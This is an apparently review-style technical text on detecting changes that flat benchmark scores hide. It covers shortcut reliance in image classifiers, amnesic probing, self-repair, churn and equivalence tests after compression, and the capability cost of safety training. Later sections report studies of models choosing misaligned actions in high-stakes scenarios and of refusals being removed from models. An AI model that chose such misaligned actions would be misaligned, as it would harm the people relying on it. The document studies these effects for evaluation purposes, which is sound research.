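Li and colleagues built UrbanCars to study models with two shortcuts available. Each image shows a car in front of an urban or country background, with an urban or country object beside it, such as a stop sign or a cow. The model must tell urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. The background and the object each match the car in 95% of training images, independently, so both match in 90.25% of the images, exactly one matches in 9.5%, and neither matches in 0.25%.

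Li and colleagues report a separate gap for each shortcut, equal to in-distribution accuracy minus accuracy on images where only that shortcut is mismatched. Worst-group accuracy usually comes from the rare images where both are mismatched, so it can rise while one of the gaps widens. They found that many repairs, including some designed for shortcuts, reduced reliance on one shortcut but increased reliance on the other. For example, the reweighted network described earlier became more accurate on images with misleading backgrounds and less accurate on images with misleading objects.

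Treating both shortcuts can avoid the problem. In Alavi's UrbanCars experiment, changing the background altered 22.9% of a standard network's predictions, and changing the object altered 18.0%. After PEEL, these rates fell to 1.0% and 0.3%, while in-distribution accuracy dropped only from 98.5% to 97.3%.

Removing a model's reliance on one shortcut can lower its accuracy on images where another shortcut is misleading. Alavi's bird images contained two possible shortcuts, a background and a watermark. Removing reliance on the background lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on birds where only the watermark was misleading. Removing reliance on the watermark lowered it from 91.9% to 86.2% on birds where only the background was misleading. Worst-group accuracy still improved from 66.5% to 93.4% in the first case and to 85.8% in the second, so an evaluator who followed only the worst group would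 have missed the losses.

A shortcut's flip rate can rise after a repair even if its weight hasn't increased, as in the earlier three-shortcut example. Suppose the model combines the animal, which indicates the right answer 73% of the time, with two cues that are each right 95% of the time. On an image where both cues are right, reversing one makes them cancel, so the animal decides and the answer changes 27% of the time. If training removes the other cue, reversing the remaining one changes the answer every time. The margin moves by 5.9 in both cases because the reversed cue's weight is the same. Comparing margins before and after the repair can therefore help distinguish an increase in a cue's weight from the loss of another cue that had been masking its errors.

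Retraining can also change how much the model relies on each shortcut. *MiMu* (2025) compared models trained with a background shortcut, a watermark shortcut, or both. On test images with random cues, the model trained with both was more accurate than the background model and less accurate than the watermark model. *MiMu* concludes that the model had divided its reliance between the two shortcuts, although accuracy is only indirect evidence of this. If that is right, removing the watermark from the training data may produce a model that relies more on backgrounds.

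An average over the whole dataset can hide a shortcut that matters in only some images. Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, grouped images by which regions seemed to support the shortcut and which supported the task. They found several distinct patterns within single datasets, including Waterbirds, that one map for the whole dataset did not represent. Reporting shortcut sensitivity separately for each group reduces the risk of missing such a pattern, at least when the relevant groups are known.

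### Removing the information inside the network

Researchers can also try to remove a feature from a model's internal representation and see whether the model's output changes. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) did this in *Amnesic Probing* to find out which grammatical information the language model BERT uses to predict words. They trained a linear classifier, called a probe, to read a property such as part of speech from BERT's internal vectors, and then deleted the directions the probe used. They repeated this until a new probe did little better than always guessing the most common answer, and then passed the altered vectors to BERT's word-prediction layer.

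Deleting many directions could damage the model regardless of what they contain, so Elazar and colleagues also deleted an equal number of random directions. The table shows word-prediction accuracy, which was about 94% before any deletion.

| Property | Directions deleted | Accuracy without the property | Accuracy without random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
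| Detailed part of speech | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Broad part of speech | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Deleting grammatical relations did the most damage, but this is weak evidence that BERT relies on them. The deletion removed 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's vectors, and deleting 738 random directions did almost as much damage. The evidence is much stronger for detailed part of speech, where the targeted deletion lowered the score by 44 points more than the random one.

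In the last two rows, deleting information about phrase boundaries did not lower the score. The information was present, since a probe could identify the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, against 59% for guessing. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT uses phrase boundaries in an earlier layer and no longer needs them at the end. When they repeated the test with the target words hidden, as in BERT's training, deleting the information about phrase starts and ends lowered the score by 0.8 and 1.5 points, compared with 0.3 and 0.4 for random directions. The unchanged score in the original test was therefore partly due to how they set it up.

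A score may also stay flat because the erasure was incomplete. The method removes only the information a linear probe can detect, and a nonlinear part of the model may be able to use what remains. Elazar and colleagues chose it partly because earlier research had found that adversarial training, the common alternative, also fails to remove all the information. An unchanged score after erasure is therefore weak evidence that the model ignores a feature, unless a stronger probe also fails to detect that feature.

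Later work also criticised the method for removing too much. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) compared it with two erasers that are more precise. In two of three cases, random deletions did more damage than the original method's targeted ones. By Elazar and colleagues' own rule, such a result gives no evidence that the model uses the property. Neither alternative produced this result.

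The random control can also be unreliable. *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (2023) kept only a few random directions of a model that predicts whether one sentence follows from another. With as few as three directions, accuracy could match the full model's or be far lower, depending on which ones were drawn. A researcher who tries only one random set may therefore wrongly conclude that a feature is irrelevant.

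Random changes can also affect the behaviour under study. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) steered a language model by adding a direction to its internal activations, and measured how often its output fell into a category labelled "social". A random direction lowered that share by 6.6 and 7.8 points at two of the six strengths tested. The intended direction still had a clear effect compared with the random one, raising the share by 23.7 and 33.9 points. But an intervention that moved the share by only seven points would have looked effective compared with the untreated model, even though a random change did as much. Testing several random directions would give a better idea of how much random changes normally move the share.

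### When other components compensate

Deleting part of a network can have little effect because other parts make up for the loss. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, disabled single attention layers in a language model while it recalled facts, and found that another layer often compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, a technique that randomly disables units during training and so might encourage backups. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found similar compensation for individual attention heads, the smaller units within those layers, across a broad sample of text. The amount of compensation varied between heads.

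*Copy Suppression* (2023) traced part of how GPT-2, a small language model, compensates for disabled attention heads. Given a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", certain heads copy the name "Mary" to the output, and two later heads normally suppress the predicted name. When the researchers disabled the copying heads, the two later heads suppressed the name less, which accounted for 39% of the compensation. Some other heads contributed little until the copying heads were disabled, then began to support "Mary".

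Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that some components already oppose others before anything is deleted. If one component adds 10 to the score for the right answer and a second responds by subtracting 3, deleting the first also ends the subtraction. The score falls by 7, so the drop understates the first component's contribution, even though nothing new has switched on. To test this, they weakened a key signal in steps and measured how other components responded. In four language models judging statements true or false, 68 of 81 components responded roughly in proportion to the change, and 52 of those opposed the signal.

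These results come from one task with a one-word answer, so it is unclear how far the explanation extends. Compensation was also far from complete, since replacing the one or two most important neurons with their values from a statement of the opposite truth value removed 53–57% of the models' preference for the right answer. Self-repair therefore explains a surprisingly small change in output better than it explains no change at all. A developer who disables the supposed shortcut neurons and sees no change should go back to editing the shortcut in the input. If the treated model responds to the edit as strongly as it did before treatment, it is still using the shortcut by some route.

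*Inference Dynamics* examined where image classifiers might carry such a shortcut. It ran each image through a network, along with a copy that had one cue, such as the background, removed. At each layer, it replaced the activity at the cue's location with the activity from the copy. In early layers, this changed the prediction about as much as removing the cue from the image did. In later layers, it had little effect because the cue's influence had already spread to other parts of the representation. This lasting loss of effect occurred in 86–93% of the image and cue pairs, typically starting about 60% of the way through the network. A correction to a late layer at the cue's original location can therefore leave the output unchanged even when the cue strongly affects the answer.

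The study also measured how far each model's predictions remained from those it would make without the cue, which in Waterbirds is the background. Refitting the last layer with DFR reduced this influence from 0.89 to 0.61, while average accuracy fell only from 96.8% to 96.1% and worst-group accuracy rose from 75.8% to 89.8%. Correcting the representation before the cue's influence had spread reduced it to 0.14, with an average accuracy of 96.3%. The two repaired models therefore differed by only 0.2 points in average accuracy, although the background still influenced the DFR model much more. The untreated model scored 0.89 but should score 1 by the paper's definition, so the comparison between methods is probably more reliable than the absolute values.

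## How much change can an unchanged score hide, and how many test items would rule it out?

Editing a shortcut, in the input or inside the network, requires knowing what the shortcut is. A cheaper check uses records the developer already has. A benchmark run shows which items the model got right, and comparing those records before and after an intervention can reveal changes that cancel in the average. Here is an invented example with 1,000 items:

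| | Right after | Wrong after |
|---|---|---|
| Right before | 640 | 60 (lost) |
| Wrong before | 60 (gained) | 240 |

The model scores 70% both times, although 120 items have changed.

net change = (gained − lost) / items = (60 − 60) / 1,000 = 0

churn = (gained + lost) / items = (60 + 60) / 1,000 = 12%

Net change is the difference between two cells of the table, and churn is their sum. On Waterbirds, for example, losses in some groups and gains in others nearly cancelled in PEEL's average. Together they imply churn of at least 1.6%, and more if items also changed in both directions within a group.

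An unchanged score can hide churn of at most twice the accuracy or twice the error rate, whichever is smaller. This is because every lost item was right before, every gained item was wrong before, and the two groups are the same size. At 70% accuracy, the limit is 60% of the items. At 98%, it is 4%, but this low limit is not evidence that the model is stable, because a model can change a lot and still get very easy items right.

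### Evidence from compressed models

Researchers studied churn before they applied the idea to large language models. *Maintaining Stability and Plasticity for Predictive Churn Reduction* (2023) focuses on "negative flips", items that an old model gets right and its replacement gets wrong, because they damage users' trust. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) then measured changes in both directions in language models compressed to use less memory and cost less to run. Most of these models were quantised, meaning they stored their weights at lower numerical precision. Six quantisation schemes kept accuracy within 2 points of the original on seven tasks, but churn reached 13.6%.

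Gains nearly balance losses, which is a little puzzling. On a question with four options, any change to a right answer makes it wrong, but a changed wrong answer becomes right only if it lands on the one correct option. Dutta and colleagues explain the balance by the model's lower confidence in its wrong answers. These tend to be near-ties between two options, so a small disturbance changes them more often. In one 70-billion-parameter model, 4-bit quantisation changed 5.0% of the right answers and 13.2% of the wrong ones on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions.

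Suppose the model originally answered 65% of the questions correctly. It would then go from right to wrong on about 3.3% of all items and change its answers on another 4.6% that it had gotten wrong. If half of those new answers were right, it would gain 2.3%. The score would fall by about one point, but churn, the share of items that switched between right and wrong, would be 5.6%. The models with high churn were also worse at open-ended conversation, so the changes weren't confined to borderline exam questions.

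Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, collected public item-by-item results for 1,707 comparisons of a compressed model with its original. Median churn was 12.0%, about five times the median net change of 2.2 points. In 145 comparisons the two models had exactly the same accuracy, but in 128 of these they differed on individual items.

In the most extreme case, the test had 198 questions from one MMLU subject. The compressed model missed 34 questions (17.17%) that the original had answered correctly, and correctly answered 34 that the original had missed. Their scores were identical, although about a third of the questions had switched between right and wrong. Singh warns that such exact ties are more likely to occur by chance on a small test. If each of the 68 switches had been equally likely to be a gain or a loss, the gains and losses would have matched exactly about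 one time in ten.

The same cancellation of gains and losses can occur when comparing two treated models. Singh compressed four models with two popular methods, GPTQ and AWQ, and tested each on two benchmarks. Both methods use a sample of text to decide how to round the weights, and Singh repeated the experiment with five different samples. In one case, the methods' average scores differed by only 0.58 points, but on 17.7% of items one compressed model was right and the other was wrong. Changing only the text sample reversed which method scored higher in five of the eight combinations of model and benchmark. A half-point difference between two safety interventions may also be due to chance, so it may be a poor basis for choosing between them.

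### How much churn is noise?

Some churn appears even when nothing of interest has changed, so churn needs to be compared with a baseline. *Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) compared successive versions of two small language models on 2,000 exam questions, asking each question ten times. Accuracy rose by 2.8 points from Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3. Performance improved on 15.3% of questions by more than repeated sampling could explain, and got worse on 12.7%. Qwen 3 did better in economics, physics and psychology but worse in law.

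For the other pair, two versions of Llama 3, Cacioli also ran the usual test with one answer per question. It flagged 329 questions as changed, but 83 of them had not changed reliably over ten attempts. It also missed 179 of the 425 questions that had.

Even a model set to choose its most likely answer every time isn't perfectly repeatable. *Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero* (2026) studied speeding up a large model by having a smaller one draft its text. With strict checking of the draft, the output should in principle match the large model's own, but rounding differences changed the wording of 9.3% of responses. Only 10 of 2,859 responses (0.35%) changed category on the safety tasks.

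Singh found that changing only the rule for extracting the final answer raised one model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 23.2% to 56.6% on the same outputs. A before-and-after comparison therefore needs identical prompts, settings and scoring. To get a baseline, the developer can run the untreated model twice and measure the churn between the runs. If the intervention involves retraining, a copy retrained on harmless data would give a better baseline, because it would include the churn that any retraining causes.

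Guessing on multiple-choice questions adds churn too. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, subtract an estimate of it. With k options per question, they estimate the share of items lost by chance as

chance losses = (1 − accuracy before) / (k − 1) × (1 − accuracy after).

With four answer options and 70% accuracy before and after, the formula subtracts 3% of items for losses and 3% for gains. This correction for guessing may be too small. A model that knows the answers to 60% of the questions and guesses on the other 40% also scores 70%. If it guessed afresh on those same questions, it would lose 40% × 1/4 × 3/4 = 7.5% of all items and gain another 7.5%. So 15% of items would change between right and wrong with no change in knowledge, compared with the 6% that the formula subtracts. Real models don't guess completely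 afresh, so the true figure is probably below 15%.

### Churn in safety-trained models

Singh's five-to-one ratio for compression may not hold for safety training, so it would need to be measured there. Unlike compression, which is meant to leave every answer unchanged, a safety intervention is meant to change some answers, and it may disturb unrelated ones more or less than compression does. Item-by-item results are much scarcer for safety training than for compression.

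The nearest substitute is the study by Harmon and colleagues, which covered almost 30 combinations of model and further training. Instruction tuning, which teaches a text predictor to follow requests, caused low to moderate losses overall, with larger ones in questions about culture and general knowledge. It also brought substantial gains in mathematics, although these may come from better use of existing knowledge. The study doesn't separate safety training from the rest of the process, so we can't tell from it how much of this change safety training causes.

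*Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026) compared a targeted change to refusal behaviour in six models with a random change of the same kind. No model's score on 1,000 MMLU questions moved by more than 2.1 points under either change, so the scores gave little indication of which change was targeted. *How Fragile Is Safety Alignment at Frontier Scale?* (2026) found that after most of a model's refusals were removed, about as many answers to capability items went from wrong to right as from right to wrong. There was no significant difference on any test, but the confidence interval for MMLU still included a drop of 3.7 points.

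### No significant difference is not equality

That last result illustrates why failing to find a difference does not establish that two scores are equal. The usual significance test for paired results, McNemar's test, uses only the items whose results changed and checks whether losses and gains are too unequal to be due to chance. A small benchmark has few such items, so the test will often miss a real loss.

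The uncertainty is easy to estimate. Each item contributes −1 if the model lost it, +1 if the model gained it and 0 otherwise. When net change is close to zero, the variance of these values is simply the churn, so

standard error of net change = √(churn / items).

With 200 items and 12% churn, the standard error is about 2.4 points. A true loss of 4 points would produce a significant result only a little more than a third of the time. The developer would usually report no significant drop, even though the model had become noticeably worse.

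An equivalence test puts the burden of proof on the claim that the score has changed little. The developer first declares a margin, the largest acceptable change, and then tries to reject the possibility that the true change is at least that large. The standard procedure uses two one-sided tests. For a margin of 2 points, one test must reject a loss of 2 points or more, and the other a gain of 2 points or more. With each test at the 5% level, this is the same as requiring the 90% confidence interval for the net change to lie entirely between −2 and +2.

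A difference can be statistically significant and still pass an equivalence test. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) tested whether safety scores change when a model runs inside software that organises its work into steps or divides it among several agents. One such setup had an effect that was statistically significant but also equivalent to zero within a 2-point margin. The effect was probably real but too small to matter by the declared standard. When the study tested each benchmark separately, only 4 of 12 comparisons were equivalent, and two of the setups lowered the score on a social bias benchmark by about 8 points.

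A developer has to choose the margin before seeing the results, because almost any result can pass if the margin is chosen afterwards. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calculated its margins from the data, by finding the narrowest one that each result would pass. It therefore calls them exclusion bounds, which rule out effects of at least that size, and doesn't claim equivalence. It treats one result as inconclusive because the bound was so wide.

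### How many items?

For a given churn and margin, Singh's formula for the number of items is

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × churn / margin².

The 1.645 comes from testing at the 5% level, and the 0.842 from requiring an 80% chance of passing the test when the true change is zero. With 12% churn and a margin of 2 points, this gives 6.18 × 0.12 / 0.02², or 1,855 items. A 1-point margin needs four times as many, 7,420, because the formula divides by the square of the margin.

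The 80% chance of passing applies to each of the two tests separately. With 1,855 items, the standard error is 0.80 points, and the 90% interval extends 1.32 points either way. The observed change must therefore be within 0.68 points of zero to pass both tests. If the true change is zero, that happens only about 60% of the time. Raising the chance of passing both to 80% means replacing 0.842 with 1.282, which increases the requirement to about 2,570 items. The smaller figure is right for a developer who only wants to rule out a loss, as is often the case after a safety intervention.

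The table applies the formula to Singh's median churn for three benchmarks and for all comparisons together. GPQA is a set of difficult science questions.

| Benchmark | Median churn | Items to rule out a 2-point loss | Items to rule out a 2-point change either way | Items to rule out a 1-point loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 4.8% | 749 | About 1,040 | About 3,000 |
| GSM8K | 7.7% | 1,184 | About 1,640 | About 4,740 |
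| MMLU | 14.0% | 2,164 | About 3,000 | 8,656 |
| All comparisons | 12.0% | 1,855 | About 2,570 | 7,420 |

GPQA needs fewer items than MMLU, even though it is harder, because the compressed models changed fewer of their answers on it. Difficulty can still matter indirectly, since Dutta and colleagues generally found less churn on easier tasks. These figures all come from compression, so a developer should measure churn on the treated model before relying on them. At 20% churn, ruling out a 2-point loss would take about 3,100 items.

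Comparing the models item by item typically requires 1,855 items, while treating the two runs as unrelated samples would require 7,722. Pairing reduces the number because it removes the variation that comes from some questions being harder than others, which affects both models equally.

It is often more practical to start from the benchmark and calculate the smallest loss it could rule out. If there is truly no change and churn is 12%, a 1,000-item benchmark has an 80% chance of ruling out a loss of 2.7 points. For the same chance, the smallest loss is 6.1 points with 200 items, and about 0.8 points with the full MMLU test, which has 14,042 questions and 14% churn.

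These numbers all hold only if the true change is zero. If the intervention lowers the true score by 1 point, a developer with a 2-point margin has only 1 point of that margin left and needs 7,420 items instead of 1,855. If it lowers the score by 2 points or more, adding items won't help, because the model isn't equivalent by the declared standard.

The formula also ignores variation between training runs. Singh found that changing the text sample used for compression moved MMLU accuracy by 1.6 to 5.9 times the sampling error from the choice of questions. A test on one treated model can therefore support a claim about that model, but a claim about the intervention in general needs several training runs.

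The approximation becomes unreliable when very few items change. *Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero* tested 27 comparisons against a 3-point margin, and 25 passed. The other two had an observed difference of zero and failed only because of how the study calculated the interval near the maximum score. Exact methods for small counts avoid this problem.

### Published claims of equivalence

Singh also audited 16 claims from research papers, model descriptions and software documentation that a compressed model was as good as its original. None came with a margin declared in advance. Ten used only words such as "negligible", and the other six gave a measured result, such as the percentage of the original score that the model retained. No source released item-by-item results for the tasks in its claim, so nobody else could calculate churn or run the paired test.

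Eleven of the 16 claims could be assessed numerically, and ten of those had enough items by the formula at a 2-point margin. The exception was the original GPTQ paper, which had 1,838 items and needed 2,010, though a slightly lower estimate of churn would have made 1,838 enough. Of the five claims that could not be assessed, four came from sources that left out something essential, such as the number of items. Churn had to be estimated from other comparisons, and the audit used the more lenient formula, so some of the ten might fall short under a stricter one. The audit doesn't show that any of the claims is false.

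Most of the 1,707 comparisons neither passed the equivalence test at a 2-point margin nor showed a significant difference, often because they had too few items. Singh divided them into comparisons of older compressed models made by volunteers and of newer ones released by a single company. In the older group, 4.9% passed the equivalence test and 26.5% showed a significant difference, compared with 17.2% and 6.1% in the newer group.

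### What passing the test supports

A safety intervention that passes an equivalence test on a general benchmark probably caused little net loss in the abilities that the benchmark covers. Passing is not evidence that the intervention removed the unwanted behaviour, which needs a separate measure with its own assay sensitivity. An intervention that did nothing would pass most easily, because it would cause almost no churn.

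*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* used an equivalence test alongside a positive control. The test put an upper bound of 0.15 percentage points above chance on any ability to tell real changes from sham ones. Chance was 50%, and the positive control scored almost 100%.

Unlike accuracy, churn can reveal that the untreated model was loaded twice by mistake. In that case there will be almost no churn, and perhaps none if the settings are repeatable. Churn well above the baseline shows that the intervention changed the model, but a random change to the weights could also produce it. High churn on unrelated questions is, if anything, a reason to look for side effects.

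The developer can then look at which items changed. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026) does this for prompt revisions, tracking the items each one gains and loses. Predicting which items will be lost seems much harder. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) compared several warning signs that take little compute, such as low confidence and shifts in the model's output probabilities, and none worked everywhere. But sorting the changed items by subject is easy and would have revealed Qwen 3's decline in law.

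### Changes that right-or-wrong scores miss

A model with low churn on a multiple-choice test can still behave very differently elsewhere. In *The Benchmark Illusion*, Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026) pruned an 8-billion-parameter model, removing half its weights to compress it, and gave it the same questions in two formats. In one format the model wrote its own answer, and in the other it scored four possible answers and the highest-scoring one counted as its response.

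Multiple-choice accuracy fell only from 90.0% to 86.8%. Wen and colleagues then looked at the questions that the original model had answered correctly in both multiple-choice and written form. After pruning, the model still chose the right answer but no longer wrote it for 12% of these questions in English, 34% in Russian, 39% in Swahili and 50% in Bengali. A developer who relied on the multiple-choice score would have missed most of this damage.

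The answers had usually become less likely without disappearing. For the affected questions, the first word or word fragment of the right answer typically ranked third or fourth among the model's possible continuations, and the model normally writes only the top one. On a smaller set of questions, pruning reduced written accuracy from 46.9% to 37.8%, but the chance that at least one of ten varied attempts contained the right answer fell only from 57.0% to 56.3%. Adding one worked example to the prompt also recovered much of the lost accuracy. In Swahili, it reduced the loss caused by pruning from 23.5 points to 5.5.

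Varied attempts recovered far fewer of the missed answers in Bengali and Telugu than in Swahili, and smaller models more often lost the ability to recognise the answer as well. These results come from aggressive compression, so they don't show that safety training has the same effect. They still give a developer good reason to test written answers as well as multiple choice, particularly if the treated model will mostly write.

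Both formats still depend on someone choosing the questions. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for differences nobody had thought to test. The method gives the original and treated models the same prompts, grouped by topic. For each group, a language model reads about 20 pairs of responses and proposes a description of how the two models differ. Another language model then uses the description to guess which model wrote each of a new set of responses. The method keeps a description only if these guesses beat chance after a correction for the number of descriptions tested.

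They first checked the method on known differences by instructing one copy of a model to adopt a persona. In all four runs for each of 36 personas, at least one surviving description identified the persona, even though the prompts were about other traits. They then applied the method to three real interventions. The table shows the average number of surviving descriptions over three runs.

| Intervention | Values and personality (135 groups) | Open-ended completions (50 groups) | Common misconceptions (15 groups) |
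|---|---|---|---|
| Training on another model's reasoning | 108 | 25.3 | 12.7 |
| Editing ten facts | 41 | 37.3 | 12.7 |
| Unlearning Harry Potter | 0 | 10.0 | 0.7 |

Unlearning here means training a model to stop showing its knowledge of the Harry Potter books. On prompts about values and personality, the comparison method found no differences between the treated model's responses and the original's. It found many differences on the same prompts for the other interventions, so it can detect some there. But this was not an equivalence test, and the method could have missed small or rare changes.

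On open-ended completions, most of which concerned particular people or things, the treated model more often left blanks, gave vague answers or got facts wrong. The differences were mild, and the judging model's scores ranked a response from the right model above one from the wrong model about 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. These results show that the side effects were small on some kinds of prompt and noticeable on others. They don't show whether the unlearning worked, because the prompts weren't designed to test knowledge of Harry Potter.

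The edited model is a clearer case of a nearly unchanged score hiding a change. When Pope and colleagues measured its personality from its probabilities of answering "yes" or "no", the scores hardly changed. But in longer responses it often drifted to politics in Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union, apparently because some of the ten edited facts were about that region. It was also more willing to justify harm or deception.

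Another approach compares the models' internal activity and can work without a set of test questions. Kassem, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving Your MNEME*, ran ordinary text through models before and after they unlearned hazardous knowledge. They trained a separate network to describe the activity of both versions using a shared list of features, and found the features that had become weaker after the unlearning. A language model then labelled those features by subject. For three models, the labels were 92–98% accurate in matching the MMLU subjects whose scores had been affected, against 47% for random choices. A developer could have found the same losses by reading the MMLU scores subject by subject, so the method would be most useful for abilities that no existing benchmark covers, where its accuracy is also hardest to check.

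## What do flat capability scores show after safety training?

Safety training teaches a language model to refuse harmful requests or to behave better in some other way. Researchers call any general capability lost in the process the alignment tax or safety tax. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, define it as

alignment tax = general score before safety training − general score after it.

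Nothing in this formula measures safety.

*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of the tax that counts any gain as zero. Averaged over many benchmarks, this version overstates the capability loss because it counts only the noise that lowers scores. If capabilities had not changed and each measured difference had a standard error of 2 points, the average tax would still be about 0.8 points.

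### Large losses in reasoning models

Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer, and safety training can badly damage this ability. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained three 32-billion-parameter reasoning models on 1,000 safety examples each, comparing two kinds of example. DirectRefusal pairs a harmful question with a short, fixed piece of reasoning and a refusal. SafeChain uses long reasoning written by another model, and its creators had reported that it could improve reasoning on some benchmarks. The table shows accuracy on the GPQA science questions and the share of 1,000 harmful prompts that drew an answer that a moderation model judged harmful.

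| Model | Safety data | GPQA accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | DirectRefusal | 58.6% → 35.4% | 60.4% → 0.8% |
| | SafeChain | 58.6% → 51.5% | 60.4% → 30.8% |
| DeepSeek32B | DirectRefusal | 55.6% → 40.4% | 50.7% → 6.3% |
| | SafeChain | 55.6% → 54.5% | 50.7% → 42.1% |
| LIMO32B | DirectRefusal | 49.5% → 34.8% | 29.5% → 1.2% |
| | SafeChain | 49.5% → 41.4% | 29.5% → 30.5% |

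The largest loss was in s1.1-32B after DirectRefusal. Its average score on GPQA and two mathematics tests fell from 63.4% to 32.5%, below the 40.8% that the underlying model scored before any reasoning training.

The only nearly flat result was DeepSeek32B after SafeChain, which lost one point on GPQA, or two of the 198 questions. It also had one of the smallest improvements in safety. In these six runs, larger drops in GPQA scores mostly came with larger drops in harmful answers. For this kind of training, a flat reasoning score is therefore mild evidence that the training did little to improve safety.

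LIMO32B after SafeChain is the exception. It lost 8 points on GPQA without becoming safer, and its rate of harmful answers rose by one point. Some of the GPQA loss may be noise, since with churn of 20% the standard error on 198 questions is about 3 points.

A follow-up, *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2026), used a smaller model, s1.1-7B, and three sets of safety data. It reports the average score on four reasoning benchmarks, the average score on three safety tests, and the rate of harmful answers on the prompts that Huang and colleagues used.

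| Safety data | Reasoning | Safety | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | 38.3% | 55.1% |
| DirectRefusal | 18.5% | 99.5% | 1.2% |
| STAR-1 | 40.7% | 98.4% | 17.1% |
| R1-ACT | 21.1% | 98.4% | 40.0% |

R1-ACT reduced reasoning accuracy by more than twice as much as STAR-1 did. Its average on three of the safety tests was the same as STAR-1's, and it did much worse on the fourth. The size of the drop in reasoning accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how much safer a model has become.

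### Small losses from alignment pretraining

Changing a model's pretraining data seems to lower capability scores less. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, with synthetic documents about AI systems facing high-stakes choices making up about 1% of the training text. Some models were trained on documents in which the AI chose the aligned action, and others on documents in which it chose the misaligned one. The researchers then gave each model thousands of scenarios with two possible actions and counted how often it chose the misaligned one.

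Before any further training, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time on the main set of questions. The rate was 9% for the model trained throughout on text about aligned AI and 51% for the one trained on text about misaligned AI. On questions for which the researchers had written no documents, the three rates were 40%, 6% and 40%, in the same order.

All the models then received the same instruction and preference training. The next table shows results after this stage, with capability averaged over seven benchmarks. "Late" means the documents appeared only in the last 1% of the base model's training.

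| Documents added | Misaligned choices | Capability average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.9% | 49% |
| Aligned AI, throughout | 13.2% | 45% |
| Aligned AI, late | 15.2% | 47% |
| Misaligned AI, throughout | 26.9% | 46% |
| Misaligned AI, late | 45.7% | 49% |

The model given misaligned documents late in training had the same average capability score as the ordinary model, but it chose the misaligned action 11 points more often. A developer comparing these models on capability alone would rank it above both aligned models.

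Tice and colleagues describe the capability loss in their aligned models as minimal, and part of it may be unrelated to alignment. When the synthetic documents appeared throughout training, the aligned ones lowered the average score by 4 points and the misaligned ones lowered it by 3. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, accuracy fell from 66% to 55% with aligned documents and to 54% with misaligned ones. The misaligned documents serve as a rough control because they add the same kind of text with the opposite message. Most of the loss probably comes from adding synthetic text to a carefully tuned dataset or from reshuffling the data, two causes the researchers suggest.

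MMLU also fell from 53% to 47% in the model given aligned documents late, a drop that is not visible in the average. With the same documents, the score fell by only a point when the researchers had first filtered most discussion of AI out of the training data, so it is hard to say what caused the larger drop. Each model took about 20,000 GPU-hours to train, too many for the researchers to repeat the runs with other random seeds.

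### The same capability score with and without safer behaviour

Sun and colleagues provide the most direct comparison, applying several kinds of safety training to the same two models and measuring safety and capability each time. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model on example answers, and direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains it on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. In the table, StrongREJECT is a set of harmful requests, scored so that higher is safer. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions, and SimpleQA asks short factual questions.

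| Model | Safety training | StrongREJECT | MMLU | IFEval | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 56.6 | 71.1 | 67.3 | 1.9 |
| | DPO | 97.7 | 66.2 | 41.2 | 0.3 |
| | DPO mixed with general data | 57.3 | 71.4 | 64.5 | 2.6 |
| | DPO with gradient projection | 85.9 | 71.6 | 63.8 | 3.1 |
| | SFT | 97.3 | 70.0 | 57.1 | 0.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | None | 44.8 | 73.5 | 64.3 | 3.3 |
| | DPO | 63.6 | 73.4 | 63.2 | 1.6 |
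| | DPO mixed with general data | 46.9 | 73.2 | 62.9 | 3.3 |
| | DPO with gradient projection | 72.6 | 72.8 | 63.4 | 3.4 |
| | SFT | 90.5 | 72.0 | 57.3 | 0.8 |

In tests on Llama and Qwen, MMLU scores alone did not show which training method had made the model safer. On Llama, mixing the safety data with general data left StrongREJECT almost unchanged, while gradient projection raised it by 29 points. MMLU was 71.4 with mixing and 71.6 with projection. On Qwen, StrongREJECT was 46.9 with mixing and 72.6 with projection, while MMLU was 73.2 and 72.8.

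The general-data runs did change the models in other ways. On XSTest, another of the safety tests, Llama's score fell from 88.5 to 63.0 and Qwen's rose from 65.5 to 78.5. Gradient projection also worsened Llama's score on a test of stereotyping, from 89.9 to 75.9. Like the others, these differences don't show in the MMLU scores.

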